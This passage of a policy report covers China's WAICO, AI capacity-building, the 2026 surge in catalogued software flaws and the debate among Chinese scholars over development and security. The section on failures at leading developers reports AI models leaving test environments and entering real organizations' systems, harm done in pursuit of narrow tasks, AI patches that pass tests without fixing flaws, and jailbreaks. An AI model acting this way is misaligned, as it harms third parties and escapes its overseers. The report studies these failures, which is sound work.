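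Safety is not one of the three, though it could be covered under the last. The reason for the change from Ma's account may simply be diplomatic, since it is easier to recruit members by offering training than by offering guidelines.

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil, South Africa and Serbia were also among the signatories. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica joined on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania the next day. That brought the total to 37 countries, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean and 3 in Europe, according to *After the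 World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* from SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. The United States, India and the members of the European Union are not among the 37.

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the briefing, Guo said China would push to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

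### WAICO's organs, votes and money

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article (Magliveras 2026). The agreement creates two organs, a Council of the member states that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join if the Council approves its application, and any member may leave with at least a year's notice.

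The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. If 38 countries had ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. China would have no veto under these rules. In the early months, a quorum could be as small as two members, if only China and two other countries had ratified.

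Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That scale has ten classes and a special one for the poorest countries. The Council may also take money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and WAICO can earn revenue from joint projects. Outside money must not distort the organization's purposes. That condition would become important if WAICO ever tested AI models, because the companies that build them could be paying for the tests.

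### Whether WAICO could impose a frontier limit

Magliveras lists four purposes in the WAICO agreement, the last of which is to address AI risks together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions: matching supply with demand, capacity-building, aligning rules and technical standards, scientific and open-source cooperation, promoting global governance alongside the UN, and working with other organizations. None of these functions is testing models, inspecting laboratories or investigating accidents.

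WAICO could come closest to setting a frontier limit through its work on rules and standards. If the Council endorsed the six-month testing rule, each member could write it into its own law, and a shared rule would make it harder for a developer to move to a more lenient member. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might even produce binding principles without a new treaty, but he cites no article that would bind members to a Council decision. Under its voting rules, 18 members could pass the rule over China's objection, but they are unlikely to try, since many of them joined hoping to get Chinese technology and training.

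Testing would require a new body, which the Council could create without amending the agreement because it may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. The testers could download Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and examine them without asking permission. But a frontier limit has to apply before release, so the testers would also need access to models that companies still keep private. Magliveras's account describes no obligation for members to provide that access.

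Enforcement looks further off. Magliveras describes no penalty for a member that ignores a decision. CCTV News reported that joining would not bring "unnecessary" (不必要的) constraints on a country's AI development. The wording allows for necessary constraints, but it was plainly meant to reassure governments that feared any constraints at all. Since the leading American developers are outside WAICO's membership, even a strict rule would mainly restrain Chinese companies.

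Before the agreement was signed, a contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, proposed giving WAICO authority to harmonize safety standards and monitor compliance, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The signed agreement includes some harmonization of standards but no compliance monitoring. As founded, WAICO can therefore discuss and recommend a limit on frontier AI, but it has no evident power to test for compliance or enforce the limit.

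### How much of the work concerns safety

Workshop timetables and project budgets would be the best evidence of what the programmes do about safety. Neither Fu's speech nor Li's message includes a timetable, and WAICO was still working towards its first operations in November. The table uses a rougher guide, counting the topics that officials and organizers name in five descriptions from May to July 2026. "Governance" covers regulation, standards and rules on data.

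| Description | Items named | On governance | On safety testing or incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu's areas for AI Plus cooperation, May | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert talks at the New York meeting, May | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Li's list of what countries need, May | 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Xi's pledges on training, centres and weather warnings, July | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| WAICO's functions, July | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 3 to 5 | 0 |

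Governance makes up 14 to 24 percent of the items. The range comes from Li's list, where data governance clearly counts as governance, but national AI strategies and "inclusive public institutions" might not involve regulation. Neither testing nor incident response is a separate item.

This counts only headings. A day on governance may include an hour on testing, and WAICO's work on technical standards could cover test methods, so zero is probably too low for testing. Governance's share of spending, however, may well be below 14 percent, because computing centres cost far more than seminars. The absence of incident response is more significant, because the weak-links claim depends on help with defence, and a team that can respond to a breach is one of the cheaper forms of that help. Sangfor's security centre in Southeast Asia offers it, but none of the five descriptions mentions it.

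If the programmes taught more about safety, it would also matter which kind they taught. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak Asian studies institute CEIAS, that institutions which train officials and set standards gradually shape what counts as good practice. An official who learned anquan testing in China, where it leans towards banned content, might come home able to test whether a chatbot gives subversive answers but not whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Some governments would value that skill, but it would do nothing about frontier risk.

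### What recipient governments ask for

Developing countries' own priorities also shape the ordering in these programmes. Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN and co-chair of the Group of Friends, said in May 2026 that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the divide between rich and poor economies. He said Zambia was no longer asking whether to engage with AI, but how to do so according to its own development priorities. *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Minlu Zhang, China Daily, 2026) also quotes him as saying that capacity-building "is not a transfer, it is a partnership". Other delegates from developing countries worried about unequal access to infrastructure and expertise.

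In Zhang's report no delegate asks for help with testing models. That is understandable, because a ministry without reliable computing power has little to test and more urgent things to buy. A donor that gave these governments what they requested would also put applications and infrastructure first, so the programmes' content is weaker evidence of China's own priorities than it first appears. China does choose what to add, however, and it could almost certainly have included a week of incident response training without giving up a data centre.

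The recipients' accounts of what they have received are much less detailed. According to CGAIG, delegates in New York praised the group highly and hoped for further cooperation frameworks and practical measures, which suggests that they thought much of the practical work was still to come. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported a similarly forward-looking comment from Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. None of these reports has a recipient naming a law, a testing office or a working system that came out of a workshop, although Chinese state media and a Chinese government partner had good reason to publicize such a result.

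Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO, is a more concrete example, although it came about largely through companies. The Malaysian firm Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Yao and colleagues present this as sovereign AI. Malaysia can run and modify these models at home, and its engineers can test them without a foreign company's permission. This is the most convincing support for the claim that building AI capacity helps a country govern AI.

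Malaysia also acquires whatever faults the models have. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of the models its members adopt. She also says that, on present evidence, the organization mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries.

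Foreigners may not always be able to download those open models. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to keep allowing it, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. If downloads stopped, a ministry could keep using its existing copy but would miss later versions, including any that fixed a safety fault.

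## What events of 2025 and 2026 show about capability and safety

If capability brings safety, the effect should appear early in software security. In 2026, AI systems became good enough to find many flaws in programs people had relied on for years. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before an attacker exploits it.

Security researchers record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck estimates that searching for flaws with AI accounts for most of the surge. No single company's models explain the surge, though, since VulnCheck had credited Anthropic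 with only 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5 percent of the year's total.

A longer catalogue of flaws does not by itself make software more or less safe, because most of the flaws were already in the programs and a search only changes who knows about them. Safety improves if defenders then repair more flaws before attackers exploit them.

### What attackers did with the new flaws

VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4 percent or so, but the number of catalogued flaws has doubled. If the share was the same in both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws catalogued in 2025 and about 1,400 of those catalogued by mid-November 2026.

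Other counts show slower growth. Cisco Talos, the security research unit of the American company Cisco, found that published flaws had risen 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks had risen 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Greig (2026) reported for the news site The Record that Google's security researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 210, two-thirds more than 2025.

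The three organizations use different lists and all sell security services, but exploitation rose in all three counts. The claim could still be true, because attacks might have risen further if defenders hadn't had AI. In July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them, and estimated that attackers had used about 1 percent of the flaws AI discovered (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would support the claim, provided that people have fixed the flaws it found.

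### From discovery to repair

Anthropic's Project Glasswing allows a fairly close look at the repairs. Since April 2026 the company has given partners access to one of its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. It also searches open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
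|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

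Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted fewer fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. It listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Between 8 September and 2 November, findings grew by 11,813 and fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. On either count, most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

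KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the totals omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Patches also take time, so many recent reports would still be open anyway.

The shortage is mainly of people. In October Anthropic said it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor. Checking false alarms takes time that maintainers would otherwise spend writing repairs.

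AI can also patch software flaws, but so far it does this less reliably than it finds them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two frontier models on six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions, the accuracy of the information and the models' freedom to explore. A patch passed only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few passed, and many closed only some of the routes or satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying problem. Six hard cases are a small sample, the researchers work for a company that sells security software, and newer models may do better. But the study is a reason not to treat "AI capability" as one quantity that raises every kind of protection together.

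### Whether countries with few specialists patch more slowly

The weak-links claim, that countries without technology become openings for attackers, implies that places with few specialists take longer to patch software flaws. The 2026 counts can't test this because they cover flaws in the software itself, and the same software runs in Lusaka and London. A direct test would compare how long similar organizations in different countries take to install the same patch. The figures on African infrastructure and regulation that Algeria's foreign minister gave the Security Council describe conditions that make slow patching likely in some places, but they don't show how slow it is.

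Delays in installing security patches became more dangerous in 2026. Google's researchers found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study published patches and attack critical flaws. A patch shows a skilled reader roughly where the flaw was, so publishing it puts anyone who hasn't yet installed it in more danger.

In a hypothetical case, one ministry installs patches in 3 days and another in 30. If attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into an attack, the slow ministry is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts that time to 5 days, the slow ministry is exposed for 25 days, while the fast one is still safe. Progress in frontier AI has then made the slow ministry less safe, even though its own practices haven't changed.

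This partly supports the weak-links claim, because helping the slow ministry matters more than it used to. But the ministry needs a list of its systems, software that still receives updates, and staff to install those updates. It doesn't need to train a model, and it could still lack all three even if the country had its own AI industry.

### Failures at the most capable developers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to reports by CNN on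 Meta in August and The Indian Express on Google in September.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for incidents in its transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of transcripts in which the company found a fourth incident in August, dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. One outside partner had built all four tests. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

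The error was human and quite ordinary, but Anthropic did not put all the blame on it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) names a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents accompanying earlier models, so knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

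In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This 21 percent rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the runs also lacked the usual safeguards. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate either, because most of those transcripts came from settings with no route to the internet.

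These accounts show no sign that people had lost the ability to stop the models, so the incidents are not loss of control in the strict sense. In Anthropic's four cases, though, the company learned only afterwards that there was anything to stop. Anthropic is one of the most capable developers in the world, yet the January incident went unidentified for about seven months.

Capability was a necessary part of the problem, because a weaker model with the same accidental connection would probably have got nowhere. It also helped with the remedy, because Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the wider search had flagged, which no human staff could have read. This gives some support to the governing-capacity claim, that building AI teaches a country to govern it. But Anthropic began its search because a competitor had disclosed an incident, and Britain's institute found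 the other case without building a frontier model.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an American research group that tests frontier models, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

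Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in August. In the part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also makes claims about the models' aims and its own safeguards. Anthropic lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

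METR's review of this part came out on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

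This is a problem for the view that capability brings safety. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, each improvement weakens the case for calling it safe, and safeguards or training have to make up the difference. On that evidence, they had not yet done so.

The available margin may also be shrinking. In November METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research with much fuller access to private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Two weeks later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A developer that relies on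 its models' limits for safety could therefore lose that protection before its tests show it.

Anthropic's successive models offer a rough test of whether control keeps up with capability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports. The post also reports that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. A single step on a company's own scale is weak evidence, and the new rating may reflect better knowledge of old faults, but the rating should have fallen if development makes AI safer.

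### Safety practice in China and the United States

Chinese companies have built highly capable models since at least early 2025, and some kinds of safety work grew during the same period. In December 2024 an industry alliance published AI safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the institute that drafted them. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their work on risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research, though CAICT counts these disclosures without grading them.

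The shared tests are narrower than the commitments. The same alliance runs a safety benchmark that covers content, data security and ethics. In CAICT's tests, language models produced false statements in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 percent. These error rates would be useful to a hospital buying a model, but they give little evidence about whether the model would resist correction or help somebody build a weapon.

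CAICT uses foreign examples when it discusses capability thresholds for severe harm. It describes work by METR and by the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It uses Alibaba to illustrate a company's basic safety limits, which cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, but it uses OpenAI to illustrate frontier risk, citing a framework that ties a model's release to its level of risk. An industry guide is not a complete survey, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and China's national safety framework do address frontier dangers. Still, a Chinese institute writing for Chinese companies would have had every reason to choose a domestic example if a good one had been available.

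American developers have also given outside evaluators more access to their internal systems than Chinese developers have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working within a company might start operating without authority. No Chinese developer took part. This is weak evidence that Chinese developers are unwilling to accept outside scrutiny, because a Chinese company would have political and commercial reasons not to open its internal systems to an American group, whatever it thought of the assessment.

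It is harder to say whose models are safer. The jailbreak studies that Blablová cited count against some Chinese models, but they mostly concern misuse. CAICT admits that Chinese testers have no agreed benchmark, that results from different institutions are hard to compare, and that some companies are better able to test themselves than others. It also cites a Stanford report that found safety benchmarks scarce internationally. The incidents of 2026 make American developers look worse than companies that have published less about their failures. A company with no reported incident may have better containment or a less capable model, or it may not have looked for incidents as thoroughly as the search of 481 million transcripts did.

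CAICT itself warns in a heading of its report that continued gains in capability create problems of safety and controllability, rather than assuming that capability brings control. It explains that developers can neither predict which abilities will emerge in a larger model nor precisely control the limits of those abilities.

### Ability, willingness and duty

The two countries are easier to compare if we consider separately whether a developer can do safety work, whether it wants to, and whether it has to. Leading Chinese companies can probably do much of this work. CAICT's guide explains how testers can disguise a test as an ordinary task to expose hidden abilities, and how they can monitor a model's written reasoning along with its output. A company that can train a frontier model employs people who could apply these methods, even if many smaller companies do not.

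A company's willingness to run safety checks depends on circumstances that have little to do with its skill. Anthropic could have searched its transcripts before July 2026, but a competitor's disclosure gave it a reason to do so. Its reviewers also worked on terms the company had agreed to. A company that runs thorough checks one year may cut them the next because a rival is about to release a model.

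The link between legal duty and testing is clearer in China than in the United States. Shared Chinese testing is most developed for prohibited content, the main subject of the tests that China's registration rules require. In the United States, California adopted a law on transparency in frontier AI in the autumn of 2025, and New York adopted one on the safety of the most advanced models that December, as CAICT records. These laws can't explain everything American companies do, because several developers had already promised in May 2024, under voluntary commitments published by Britain, to test frontier models before release.

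The six-month testing rule would require China's leading developers to do testing they are already able to do. They would need testers, time and computing power, but not a stronger model. The smaller companies whose testing ability CAICT calls uneven would first need training and shared tools, as implied by the reading of the maxim that treats development as a precondition for security.

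## How Chinese officials and scholars judge the ordering

Chinese scholars disagree openly about how dangerous frontier AI is, but they rarely attack the maxim. Some say safety has to come first for the most advanced systems, even if progress slows. Others keep development as the goal and argue that an AI catastrophe would wreck it. Either argument could support the six-month testing rule, but only the first abandons the maxim's ranking of development first.

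Most people in this debate work at universities or state research institutes and speak for themselves, not for the government. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, and some of the most worried scholars also advise the state.

### Going slowly at the frontier

The plainest case for slowing down comes from Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Although People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed him in January 2026, his view is not official. When China Daily printed English excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (Zeng, 2026), it noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

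Zeng separates artificial general intelligence, which he regards as a tool with many uses, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and might become conscious. Even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could be catastrophic. Developers now teach models human values mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Zeng expects this method to fail for superintelligence, presumably because people could no longer understand what they were rating.

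Zeng would let developers attack, repair and retest their models as they go to deal with ordinary faults such as privacy leaks, but he wants them to slow down where a mistake could be irreversible. This is a good reply to the maxim because a country can usually make up a six-month delay, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. A supporter of the maxim could answer that coming second in a race to superintelligence might also be irreversible. Zeng proposes an international institution to coordinate governance and prevent an AI arms race, but no existing body has the power to do that.

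In the English version of the interview, Zeng says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. In the Chinese version that the news site Huanqiu reposted, Peng and Zeng (2026), the duty falls especially on developed countries (发达国家) with advanced technology. China counts itself as a developing country, so a Chinese reader could conclude that the Americans, rather than China, should slow down.

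Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has closer ties to the government. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, and dean of Schwarzman College and the university's Institute for AI International Governance. People's Daily published an interview with him at the end of July 2026, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated. In it, Xue sorted AI's dangers into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society. He called loss of control the most concerning and said it had already begun to emerge.

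Xue did not contradict the maxim, because he was ranking AI's risks against each other and not against the risk of falling behind. When the interviewer suggested that China's collective memory made it afraid of missing a technological revolution, he agreed that the concern existed. But he added that China was now in the leading group and had a responsibility to explore the way forward. If others accept that, the fear of falling behind becomes a weaker reason to rush.

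Xue spoke most firmly about AI that improves itself without human engineers. He said nobody could know how capable such a system might become, and "that is a stage that must be avoided." A rule against such AI would have to apply inside the laboratory, which China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover. Xue also said that more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement instead of answering.

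The warning with the highest political standing appeared in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint (脱离人类约束). Qing Yuan also warned that during an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement), AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. The byline doesn't give Qing Yuan's official position. An essay in Qiushi is a good guide to what the Party considers acceptable to say, but it is not an instruction to ministries.

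Qing Yuan calls this danger more alarming than the deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons mentioned in the same paragraph, but does not rank it against the AI divide, which the next paragraph discusses. The essay fits the mutual-dependence reading, but its account of what "security" has to cover is much more serious.

### If a catastrophe would end development

Accidents can damage a technology's prospects, as they did with nuclear power. Weng (2025), in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for the worst that AI could do. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, published the article in an academic journal. The article starts from the sociological idea that advancing modernization also produces forces that block it. Weng argues that an extreme AI accident could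 be one of those forces.

A closely related argument is that a catastrophe would end development, either through the damage it caused or because the public would no longer accept the technology. The diplomat Sun Xiaobo came close to making this argument in August 2026, when he said there would be no development without security.

By this argument, the maxim itself supports testing rules. If lack of development is the greatest insecurity, then the worst event is whatever stops development for the longest time, and a catastrophe could stop it for far longer than a testing rule would.

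How strict the limits should be depends on how much delay they cause and how much they are likely to prevent. Suppose that a catastrophe would halt AI development for ten years and that outside testing delays a model by six months. Counting only lost time, the test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 10). If the halt would last 50 years, the threshold falls to 1 point.

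Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from any one model below 1 percent could therefore accept the argument and still refuse the test. Counting the people who would die makes the case for testing much stronger, but that case no longer rests on development alone. The reinterpretation is politically useful, but it undercounts the harm it is meant to prevent because it leaves out those deaths.

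Weng asks for much more than one round of testing. Designers, in Weng's view, should treat the worst case as certain, not as a small probability. Weng would place models that can write code by themselves in a high-risk class with monthly audits, which would now include every leading model. Critical systems would need a physical cut-off that works independently of their software. If an extreme danger appeared anywhere, regulators could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until they had assessed them. Developers would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme harm.

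The safety threshold, or "floor", at the centre of this plan can move. Weng defines it as the point up to which people can still control a particular system, and wants developers to keep recalibrating it because a fixed threshold would either hold back development or go out of date. But developers could also move it in their own favour. To guard against this, Weng proposes outside review, with reasons given for each change, so the plan depends on reviewers being able to reject changes.

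### Falling behind and being left out

Six months before Qing Yuan's essay, Qiushi published one by Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, opens by citing Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. Given Yu's post and his reference to Xi, this is closer to an official position than anything Zeng or Weng has written.

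Other writers think fear of AI is itself a hazard. The theory journal Hongqi Wengao invited Yang Jianlei and two other scholars to discuss AI's risks. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang (2026) describes AI as a tool without consciousness, values or moral responsibility, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang worries about China's dependence on foreign chips for training advanced models, its habit of following other countries' breakthroughs, and the dominance of foreign software.

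Dependence is a weakness, but the argument about consciousness doesn't show that loss of control is a small danger. The OpenAI agent that got out of its training environment in September 2026 needed only a task and a hole in the network, whether or not it was conscious. Yang also writes that outside pressure has often spurred innovation, including China's search for cheaper ways to build AI. If so, export controls may threaten Chinese development less than Chinese diplomats suggest.

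Suspicion of foreign motives makes the case for caution harder to win. According to Thorbecke (2026) in the Bloomberg opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Even if some foreigners do have that motive, their warnings could still be true.

Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, spoke about AI in March 2026 at the China Development Forum, a state-run conference in Beijing. He now heads the Chinese Society for Sustainable Development and no longer speaks for the ministry. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he set four goals for AI, listing speed first and safety and control last, and then said that people must resolutely prevent AI from gaining abilities beyond human control. The order of the goals suggests that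 development takes priority, but his later statement sets an absolute limit that no gain in speed could override.

For many developing countries, the danger is being excluded rather than losing a race. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that put 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital in a few developed countries. He argues that countries without models also have little say over the rules. This is a good reason to give them a vote on a frontier limit, but it doesn't show that they would be safer without the limit. A country that builds no frontier models loses little directly from a rule on testing them, though it may have to wait longer for the products.

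### Whether to treat AI like nuclear weapons

Foreign proposals for strict control of AI often borrow from nuclear arms control. In 2023, for example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) call the comparison a trap in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. Both are associate professors of international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and they speak for themselves in the article, which appeared in an academic journal.

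They make three main objections:

- **Spread:** nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories. AI depends on open collaboration and becomes valuable when people use it widely, which makes it more like solar power.
- **Knowledge of the danger:** nuclear regulators know what the danger is but may not know where it is. With AI, nobody can reliably predict either, a condition the two scholars call "common ignorance" (共同无知).
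- **Politics:** the comparison casts China and the United States as Cold War rivals, although their economies are closely connected and many other states matter.

They conclude from this that nuclear-style controls would restrict access, slow innovation and widen the AI divide, and might still miss the real dangers. Latecomers might also rush to develop AI before the rules shut them out, remembering how the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited countries without nuclear weapons.

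The objection about spread is strong for existing models that anyone can download. It is weaker for new frontier models, since Xue said in July 2026 that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to train them. A rule for a handful of laboratories need not restrict a hospital in Kenya that uses an older model. The point about common ignorance can also support the other side, because not knowing what a model can do is a reason to test it before release.

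Su and Jia approve of some controls, including risk assessment, audits and grading by level of risk. They even suggest regulating the components that allow AI to spread, instead of its final uses. They don't say which components, but advanced chips are an obvious candidate, and regulating those would be in some tension with their criticism of American chip controls.

Most of these objections don't apply to Weng's metaphor, because Chernobyl was an accident at a power station, not an attack. Someone who rejects arms control as a model for AI can still learn from reactor safety, including its use of independent inspectors and backup systems.

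Scholars at CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua, are more willing to restrict powerful models. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of papers on AI misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, the associate research fellow Sun Chenghao proposes multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment. Sun thinks American controls, such as the January 2025 rule on AI chips and models, mainly serve competition but have helped somewhat to keep powerful models from unidentified users. Su and Jia describe the same rule as a Cold War blockade and say DeepSeek showed it was futile.

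Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University and an outside expert for CISS, warns that governments and companies may withhold capacity-building help from the countries that need it, for fear that spreading skills will also help criminals and terrorists. Lu proposes sharing safety knowledge with those countries and creating a binding convention, modelled on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with minimum standards for reviewing open-source models. Of the CISS proposals, this one does most to reconcile development with control, because it would introduce the help and the rules together.

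### Who gets to name the greatest risk

All these arguments depend on someone being able to say which danger is greatest. Dong Ting (2025) doubts that anyone can do so neutrally. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in China Daily and on CISS's website, Dong treats defining AI risk as a competition in itself. In Dong's account, the United States emphasizes existential risk from frontier models, which makes its companies indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasizes ethics, where it has regulatory experience, and China emphasizes safety as a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

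Dong therefore belongs with neither the cautious scholars nor those who put development first. Dong's essay doesn't mention the maxim, but the same analysis applies. Ranking underdevelopment as the greatest danger suits a country that sells infrastructure and wants fewer export controls. That is a reason to check the ranking, though it may still be correct.

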